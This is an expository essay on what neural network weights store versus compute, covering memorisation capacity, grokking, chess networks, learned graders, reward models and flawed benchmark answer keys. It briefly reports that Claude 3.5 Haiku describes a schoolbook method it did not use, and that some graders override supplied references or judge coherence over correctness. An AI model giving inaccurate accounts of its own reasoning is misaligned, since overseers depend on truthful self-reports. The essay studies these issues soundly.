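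*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) uses a count of networks to guarantee accuracy on new questions. It proves that the number of networks describable in K bits grows at most exponentially with K. A network that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of questions fits m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. If there are 2^10,000 candidate networks and 700,000 examples, the chance that any network that inaccurate fits them all is below one in 10⁴⁴. A candidate that fits them all is therefore almost certainly right on at least 99 per cent of new questions from the same source.

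For prime numbers, the learner draws about N^δ × ln N random numbers up to N, where δ is between 0 and 1, and takes the network with the shortest description that labels them all correctly. That network mislabels at most a fraction of about N^(−δ) of all numbers up to N. With N = 10¹² and δ = 1/2, and ignoring constants, 28 million examples give an error rate of about one in a million. A grader that always answered "composite" would be wrong on nearly 4 per cent. The theorem assumes somebody has found the shortest network, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The theorem also measures a network's length after compression. The network in the proof unrolls a program that multiplies every pair of numbers up to a limit, so it has many weights, but they repeat and take few bits to describe.

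### Bits per weight

A trillion 16-bit weights occupy 16 trillion bits, but training may not use all that space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much it uses by training small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in 100 bits, the weights must hold about 604 bits of information about it.

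The total information stored in the weights rose as the researchers added sequences, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 35,700 complete sequences. Across models of different sizes, it was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra digits held very little. These figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, since another training method might store more.

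Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) counted the facts a model could retrieve to answer questions, such as a country's capital, and found 2 bits per weight, even with 8-bit weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in one family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and measured 2.00 bits on Qwen2.5-1.5B, again a lower bound. The tasks and training budgets differ, so these results need not conflict. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

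For a trillion weights, the choice among these estimates hardly matters:

| Estimate | Bits per weight | Bits in a trillion weights | Longest questions whose verdicts would all fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.78 trillion | 39 bits |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 2 trillion | 40 bits |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 41 bits |
| Every digit of a 16-bit weight | 16 | 16 trillion | 43 bits |

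The third row is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in that experiment had 20 million weights, 50,000 times fewer than a trillion. But a twentyfold difference in storage changes the last column by only four bits, and forty bits store only five letters of ordinary text.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible 100-bit questions. Even at one bit per verdict, 3.6 trillion bits could store verdicts for about one in 3.5 × 10¹⁷ of them.

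Morris and colleagues use the same number to show that you can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a model stored it or calculated it. A model that saw the question "What is 2^100?" in training and later gives all 31 digits correctly could have done either. Their experiments on real text do show a shift from storing examples to using general patterns. Models began to improve on new text only when the training set held more information than their weights could store. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them. With the largest training sets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, models completed passages they had trained on hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so general patterns accounted for nearly all the successes.

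### Adding round a clock

The clearest example of a stored method comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 with modulus 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm in the models' weights.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. With modulus 12, one hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network then combines them with the formula

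cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(60° − c × 30°). The score is 1 for c = 2, the right answer, but 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore does the same thing with several step sizes and adds the scores. With steps of 150 degrees as well as 30, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one scores 1.

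The same few formulas serve every pair of numbers. A table for modulus 113 would need 12,769 entries.

Networks trained on such tasks often show *grokking*: they fit the training examples early and start to answer new ones correctly only much later. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the examples, then gradually develops the trigonometric method alongside them, and finally loses what it memorised. So a single network can store answers at one point in training and a method at another, and its score on the training set would not reveal the change.

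*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why each unit ends up using a single step size, and traces the choice to the unit's random initial weights. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested whether the method produces the answers. Its experiments kept only the average and five wave-like components of a layer's activity. The networks still solved the task, but could not solve it without those five components.

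### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with thousands of other things, and what they learn is less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention steps copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and the right answer becomes readable about halfway through the layers. From there on, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for the model to answer correctly.

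Most of these units follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range.

A few rules can together determine an answer that none of them gives alone. For example, suppose three invented rules require the result to lie between 150 and 179, end in 8, and leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. With 34 such ranges, ten last digits and three remainders, 47 rules are enough to identify any number from 0 to 999, though more rules would be needed to derive these properties from the two numbers in the prompt. By comparison, a table of all subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative results would need 501,501 entries.

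Of the 3,200 most important units for each operation, 91 per cent matched a type of rule the researchers had defined. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The prompts the model got wrong also had plenty of relevant rules, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support.

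Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a table nor an algorithm. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules already accounted for most of the accuracy at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. Unlike in the clock networks, no general method took over later. These findings call for caution because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves and may have missed structure that people do not readily recognise. The models also read numbers up to some limit as single tokens, so they could hardly use the schoolbook method of working digit by digit.

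Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by doing two calculations at once. One estimates the total at about 92. The other finds the last digit from a stored entry in the one-digit addition table, which says that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The entry is a stored answer, but it serves as one step of a method. The model also uses it in tasks that aren't written as sums, such as predicting a journal volume's publication year from its volume number. The model's own explanation of the sum describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the two calculations it used.

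Language models do not necessarily use a clock algorithm, even when it would suit the problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Chess without search

Unlike arithmetic, chess has no short, exact method that anyone can run, which makes it more like the questions people would want a grader for. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained what amounts to a chess grader, which takes a position and a proposed move and returns a score.

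They took 10 million human games from the Lichess site, extracted about 530 million different positions, and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. Each score is a chance of winning, sorted into one of 128 bins. The largest transformer had 270 million weights in 16 layers. To play, it scores each legal move separately and picks the best, without looking at the moves that could follow.

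In fast games against people, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Against other programs it reached 2299, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2713. Ratings from the two pools of players are hard to compare. The researchers also suspect that people resign lost positions that programs would play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

The network can't be a table of its training data. Even at 32 bits per weight, its weights would hold 8.6 billion bits, or about half a bit for each score in the training set, and a score can take up to seven bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, there is one bit for every sixteen scores. The results on new positions also suggest that the network isn't a table. Only 1.33 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles began from a position in the training set, yet the network found the entire winning sequence in 95.4 per cent of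 all the puzzles. The overlap was larger in the ordinary test games, at 14.7 per cent, mostly because games share openings.

Smaller experiments show roughly when a network has too much training data to store. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10,000 games, networks with 7 million weights or more overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. With 100,000 games, they no longer overfitted. Seven million weights hold about 25 million bits by the estimate above. That is more than one bit for each of the 17 million scores from 10,000 games, but far less than one bit for each of the 168 million scores from 100,000 games.

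The network also does not run Stockfish's algorithm. Stockfish tries moves and replies, and searches deeper in positions that need it, while the network performs the same fixed computation for every position and move. The network failed 4.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 0.2 per cent for Stockfish. Most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder per game that the opponent refuted.

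Two other weaknesses are less informative about the method. The input describes only the current position, so the network cannot detect that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When several moves all win, the network puts them in the same top bin. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Doing that once is harmless, but a player that switches plans at every move may never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions. They also let Stockfish choose the move whenever it and the network both gave the top five moves a win probability above 99 per cent, so the ratings include a little help from the engine.

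The most informative failure came in Fischer random chess, which keeps the usual pieces and moves but shuffles the back row at the start. An engine that searches needs almost no change to play it. The 9-million-weight network's rating dropped from 2054 to 1539. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the largest network as also falling closer to amateur level in this variant. The weights therefore seem to hold many patterns for judging the kinds of position that people reach in ordinary games. These patterns cover vastly more positions than any list that would fit in the weights, but unlike a search, they do not extend to every position the rules allow.

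### Look-ahead that later layers discard

A different chess network does contain something like a search. It is one of the networks used by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from games against itself, and it proposes moves in a single pass. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that this network represents later moves in the winning line and uses them to choose the next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

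Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this look-ahead decides what the network plays. They read off the move that each of its 15 layers would choose if the later layers did nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles of the same kind.

The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles. The network failed them because its late layers increasingly favoured safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one in 97 per cent of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values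 away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed.

These results are about Leela and don't establish that the network trained on Stockfish's scores also looks ahead. But they show that one set of weights can contain both a method and a collection of habits, and that the habits can override the method. Finding a sound method in a grader's weights would therefore not be enough to trust its verdicts, because one would also have to show that the verdicts come from that method.

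### Storing more in order to compute less

How much a network needs to store depends on how much time it has to answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this precise with a measure of the structure that an observer with limited time can find in data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂(1/P(X))),

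where P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data X. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the second term, the average code length, is what still looks random.

Suppose there are a million verdicts, half of them yes. A program that guesses is very short but leaves all million bits unexplained. A set of rules 20,000 bits long that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves about 469,000 unexplained, for a total of 489,000. There is also an exact method that is slow but only 1,000 bits long. If the time limit excludes it, the best program is the set of rules and the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. If the limit allows it, the epiplexity of the same verdicts falls to 1,000 bits and no bits are left unexplained.

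Finzi and colleagues observed a fall of this kind when they trained transformers to predict the state of a cellular automaton many steps ahead. The automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the entire rule. The rule they chose produces small shapes that travel along the row and collide.

At small training budgets, the best transformers predicted the final row directly. As the budget grew, these networks stored more and more structure, probably because they were learning to recognise more shapes and what happens when they meet. Past a certain budget, a transformer that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated amount of stored structure dropped abruptly, probably because the transformer had learned the eight-bit rule and was applying it repeatedly.

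The researchers regard such a drop as unusual. For natural data, where no short exact rule is within reach, they expect more computation to uncover more structure. Their simpler estimate, which uses the area under the curve of training error above its final level, is crude and typically gives several times as many bits as their more rigorous one.

They apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure make a short program, yet the trained weights take up megabytes. With unlimited time, one could rerun the training for every move instead of storing the weights. The weights are worth storing only because time is limited, and the same is true of a list of prime bases or a database of logarithms.

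The order of the data also affects how much structure the weights store. Finzi and colleagues trained one set of networks on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and another with the position first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. The position-first networks predicted their data less well but stored more structure, and after further training they were clearly better at judging which player had the advantage in a position.

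A grader that has to answer in one pass may likewise need a large stock of rules for a task that it could do with a short method if it had room to write out the steps. For example, if it had to decide in one pass whether a 64-bit number is prime, it might rely on partial patterns, such as rejecting multiples of small primes, and make mistakes.

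## What a learned grader knows without being able to work it out

Third, the views of weights differ on how much a grader knows beyond what it could work out. Experiments can address this directly by checking whether the grader's verdicts track changes in the question and improve with more computation.

### Three kinds of grader

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have modified to return a score instead of text. It reads a question and a proposed answer and scores the answer in one pass. Developers use reward models to train other models and to pick the best of several answers. Another kind of grader is an ordinary language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Either kind can receive a *reference answer*, a solution to compare with the proposed answer.

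| Grader | Stored in the weights | Computed for each answer | Supplied with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | facts, and patterns typical of good answers | one pass through the layers | nothing |
| Language model that reasons first | facts and methods | one pass for every token it writes, so later steps can use earlier results | nothing |
| Grader with a reference answer | ways of recognising that two answers agree | a comparison of the two answers | the right answer, if the reference is right |

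A reference answer is not advice in Karp and Lipton's sense, because it depends on the question itself and not just on the question's length. This makes it far more powerful than advice. A grader with a correct reference can return the right verdict on a question even if its weights contain nothing about that question.

At the other extreme, learned graders give some verdicts that no computation could settle. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how ten reward models rank single-token replies to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. Nothing in the question determines the rankings, so they must come from the weights. But because the question has no right answer, they reflect stored preferences rather than knowledge.

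### Four tests of reliance on stored answers

Suppose a question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The right answer is 3. If a grader has stored this answer but has no method for calculating areas, four predictions follow.

1. If someone moves the last corner to (5, 3), the area becomes 4, but the grader may still accept 3. It should fail whenever a change to the question makes the stored answer wrong.
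2. It should fail on facts later than its training data, because its weights cannot contain them.
3. It should gain a lot from a reference answer on any triangle whose area it has not stored.
4. It should gain little from more time to think, because it has no method to apply.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A grader that calculates badly will also gain from a reference answer. And no method could work out the result of last month's election from the question, so failing the second test doesn't show that a grader lacks methods. Trying both a reference answer and extra thinking on the same questions is more informative. If thinking helps as much as the reference, the grader could work out what it needed, but if only the reference helps, it lacked either the information or the ability to work out the answer.

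### Questions the grader cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a grader can recognise a right answer that it could not have produced. The researchers collected answers from six language models to 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, and experts wrote the other 160, on business and finance. Three analysts judged each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 13 per cent on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

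Five of the models then served as graders. In one task, a grader saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to choose between them. There were 604 such pairs. The graders could reason before choosing, and the researchers took the majority of five runs. They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. If c is 0.5, a kappa of 0.28 means 64 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.80 means 90 per cent.

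| Grader | Reference answer | κ on questions it had answered correctly | κ on questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | its own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | its own | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | written by a person | 0.91 | 0.80 |

These two graders did not give many correct verdicts on questions they could not answer. This counts against the idea that a grader knows much more than it can work out, at least for graders of this kind. Some agreement with the analysts remains without a reference, but GPT-4o's score of 0.28 has a margin of error of 0.15, and a grader can score that high by noticing that an answer looks careless. The weakest grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with the analysts so little without a reference (0.12 and 0.16) that whether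 it could answer the question itself made no clear difference.

However, the experiment can't separate failures of storage from failures of computation. A grader may get a question about lease accounting wrong because its weights lack the accounting rule or because it makes an arithmetic error, and a correct reference makes up for either.

References helped because they were correct, whether or not a person had written them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had checked, which was not a statistically significant difference. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 reached without any reference. Grading well also took more than comparing answers with the reference. When Krumdick and colleagues chose whichever answer was closest to the human reference in wording or meaning,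 their best similarity measure reached a kappa of 0.38, while the worst language model given the same references reached 0.50.

### Altered questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much changes to the input of mathematics reward models affected their scores, using 32 solutions to each question. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones, while keeping the old solution, changed the scores more than deleting the question. The effect was largest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

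Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. The first test, though, reflects well on the graders. The old solution no longer fits the new numbers, so its score should change, whereas a grader that recognised the problem and recalled its answer would have left the score alone. The reward models also changed their scores most when the researchers deleted all the working and left only the final answer, which is all a grader with a stored answer would need. Both results suggest that the graders compute rather than recall, though perhaps they only check that the steps fit together. The results don't prove that the models grade well, because the researchers measured how much the scores changed, not whether the new scores were right.

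Hiding the question from a reward model made little difference to how well it chose among solutions. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 64.4 per cent on four sets of mathematics problems. When the reward model chose the best of 16 attempts, the average rose to 66.5 per cent with the question visible and 66.1 per cent without it. This may be because solutions usually repeat the numbers they use from the question.

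Models that answer questions instead of grading them have also been tested on altered questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found signs that 13.8 per cent of 513 sampled questions had leaked into public text. The researchers then reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, without changing the right answers. The accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics, two subjects that also had high rates of leaked questions. These results suggest that the models relied at least partly on stored answers, but indirect wording also makes a question harder to understand.

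*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a cleaner method, which is to give a model only the first 60 per cent of a problem and check whether its continuation contains the right answer. If the missing part contains numbers that the solution needs, the model can't compute the answer, so a model that regularly gets it right must have stored it.

New test questions alone are less useful for detecting memorization. Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the original RewardBench, a standard test of graders. The models may have memorized some of the older questions, but the new ones are also meant to be harder, so the drop could come from memorization, difficulty, or both.

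### Facts later than the training data

Fact-checking is grading in which the answer is a claim about the world. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70.07 per cent of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 48.74 per cent of the latest claims, which came after its training data ended. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Still, with a search tool, a model found current evidence and refuted a claim it had misjudged, which suggests that it had lacked information rather than a method.

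Law naturally combines the first two tests, because an amendment can make a stored answer wrong after training has ended. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models that had no search tool on questions about recently amended statutes. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 per cent of the time, but many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have got about half of those right. Its legal reasoning was never correct. The models mostly applied the old provisions confidently and seldom declined to answer.

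These results favour stored knowledge, but the models had stored the rule rather than the verdict. Applying a repealed provision to the facts of a case still takes several steps of reasoning. More reasoning of the same kind would not have revealed that the legislature had changed the provision.

The gap between 40 per cent and zero also shows why verdicts alone can mislead. A grader can answer a yes-or-no question correctly for the wrong reason, and a tester might mistake that for knowledge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether graders can tell if documents are current, therefore scores the reason a grader gives for flagging a document as well as the flag.

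### A reference answer or more time to think

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models as graders. They gave the same models either a reference answer or the chance to write out their reasoning, which these models can also skip. The graders chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by the largest model, which has 4 billion weights.

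| What the grader had | Difficult conversations | Reasoning tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60.1 | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| A reference answer | 70.3 | 85.7 | 90.0 |
| A written marking guide | 68.9 | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| Time to think | 78.8 | 96.1 | 87.7 |

On reasoning tasks, thinking improved the grader more than twice as much as the reference did, using about two and a half times the original compute. The grader's weights already contained methods that would give the right verdict, but it could not carry them out without thinking. This is strong evidence that the grader lacked computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reference, however, because another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote it and may have made mistakes.

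For safety, by contrast, the marking guide helped more than anything else, because it specified which refusals to reward and which to penalise, and a grader can't deduce someone else's policy by thinking for longer.

On reasoning tasks, references did not help the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights. It scored 51.5 per cent without them and 50.1 per cent with them. When allowed to reason before answering, it scored 70.3 per cent. Evidently, a reference answer helps only if the grader can do enough computation to use it.

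*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, tested on three sets of grading tasks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On questions of knowledge and safety it helped little and sometimes made grading worse, in some cases by bringing in irrelevant considerations. We would expect this if a grader can work out whether a calculation is right but can only check a date against one it has stored.

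The length of the reasoning also matters. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) takes a model that chooses among candidate answers in one pass and lets it reason first, within a token limit. Limits of up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain because the model spent the tokens restating the task. Beyond 512, accuracy rose steadily and reached 94.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens. The gains came mostly on hard questions that took several steps, and the model consistently chose the answer that its written reasoning had reached. On those questions, then, the choice came from a computation that the model could not complete in one pass.

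Sometimes a grader needs information that is not in its weights and that no reasoning could supply. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

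Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on a large set of labelled claims, using three graders whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Using a better grader did not make up for missing source text. The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

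A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source either. A reference helped on single-answer questions, but a news article can have many acceptable summaries, and a reference summary shows only one of them without showing which others are wrong. A grader given a correct reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, no better than with neither. Having the article improved the grader's precision, which is the share of its complaints that point to real errors, but adding the reference summary removed 82 per cent of that improvement.

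### When the supplied answer contradicts the weights

A grader might also disregard the reference answer it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 language models to grade by the reference alone. On a set of science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type, accuracy changed as follows.

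| Grader | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Each replaced reference came with two proposed answers, one matching the replacement and one matching the original. A grader that followed the reference would judge both correctly, and one that followed only its stored belief would misjudge both. GPT-4o's score near 50 per cent fits a grader that accepts an answer only if both the reference and its own belief support it. Such a grader would reject both answers, getting one of the two right. The breakdown of results also supports this, because the graders' losses were worst on answers that matched the replacement and should have been accepted.

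This is some of the clearest evidence for stored knowledge in graders. The graders could do the task, which required only a comparison. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that matched a grader's own mistaken belief, the grader's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Neither larger models nor prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning solved the problem, though the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one.

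Evidence conflicts on whether stronger models will do better. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when it was given the right answer. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between human annotators. The same paper suggests that this bias may grow in newer models, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information. GPT-5's small losses in the table suggest the opposite, and they deserve more weight here because they come from a direct test of grading.

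Whether a grader *should* follow the reference depends on whether the reference is right. Of the 40 reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, so a grader that overruled it would have been correct, even if its instructions were to follow the reference.

### Contaminated and mistaken answer keys

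All these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right verdicts, and two well-known coding benchmarks show how badly that assumption can fail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works. The tests serve as a supplied answer key, though they are an ordinary program rather than a learned grader.

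OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the description had not asked for, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

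Models had also seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix from a short extract of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

The two faults reinforce each other. If a test demands a name that the description leaves out, a model has almost no way to pass except by guessing or remembering the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. That success is evidence of stored knowledge. For most tasks, a pass could reflect either memory or skill, and a failure might be due to a flaw in the task.

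OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the faults favour the model, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass.

Physics benchmarks have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises, they blamed the model for only 4 of 152 apparent errors. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad graders. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On a condensed matter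 physics benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent when the researchers corrected the questions and reference answers but kept the same grader.

Some of the other corrected scores are probably too high. For four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They removed the faulty ones, but any question on which the model had matched an incorrect reference answer stayed in.

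Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tried to avoid both leaked and mistaken answers. Experts contributed 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose solutions nobody had published. The researchers converted symbolic answers to numbers so that they could compare them without a language model. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web search and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both ways.

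Chandra and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. A model may also derive a formula that it doesn't look up, but memory is the more likely explanation when a problem's notation makes sense only to someone who has read a particular paper. The final answers were unpublished and too specific to guess, so the models almost certainly calculated them, although some contributors had used AI tools and the researchers could not rule out a leak. The models seem to have combined remembered formulas with new calculations.

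The experts' key also contained mistakes. Several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every case. A grader that used the original key would have rejected those answers, and a grader trained on it would have learned to reject them. The errors came to light because the model's answers differed from the key. If the model had made the same mistake as an expert, the comparison would have counted its answer as correct.

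## When can a grader's stored knowledge be checked?

An answer key can test a grader only if the key is right. Complexity theorists have studied machines that need no such key and never return a wrong verdict, even when their advice string is wrong. P/poly offers no such protection, since a machine that receives a bad string may return anything. Training is not guaranteed to produce a good string, so the fourth difference between the views of weights is how much of a grader's stored knowledge its users must take on trust.

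### Untrusted advice

*Bounds on the power of proofs and advice in general physical theories* (Lee and Hoban, 2015) distinguishes between trusted and untrusted advice providers. A user who trusts the provider can simply use the advice string, but one who does not must spend some computation checking it.

Aaronson gave this idea a formal definition in *The Learnability of Quantum States* (2007). A problem belongs to the class YP if some polynomial-time algorithm A meets two conditions:

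1. For every length n there is a string yₙ such that A(x, yₙ) is the right verdict for every input x of length n.
2. For every input x and every string y, A(x, y) is either the right verdict or "don't know".

The first condition is the definition of P/poly. The second means that a bad string can cost the user an answer but cannot produce a wrong one. (The Y stands for Yoda, the *Star Wars* sage whose advice is highly generic.)

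The machine that reads its answer to an undecidable problem from one advice bit fails the second condition, because flipping the bit flips the verdict. In YP, the string yₙ is a checkable proof of every verdict, yes or no, so every problem in YP is in NP, and so is its complement. All such problems are decidable, so no machine, however clever, could put an undecidable problem in YP.

Often only one of the two verdicts can be checked. *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly* (Goldreich and Meir, 2014) studies this case. In an ordinary NP problem, each input with the answer yes has its own proof. In an *input-oblivious* proof system, for each input length n, a single string proves every correct yes, and no string proves a false one. Problems with such proofs form the class ONP. YP consists of the problems whose yes and no verdicts both have input-oblivious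 proofs, as *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (2010) notes.

The list of prime bases is an example. A verdict of "composite" is correct with any list, because a number that fails the test for even one base is composite. But a bad list can lead to a wrong verdict of "prime", as base 2 alone does for 2,047. Goldreich and Meir prove more generally that if a randomised algorithm never returns a false yes, the string that Adleman's argument supplies is an input-oblivious proof.

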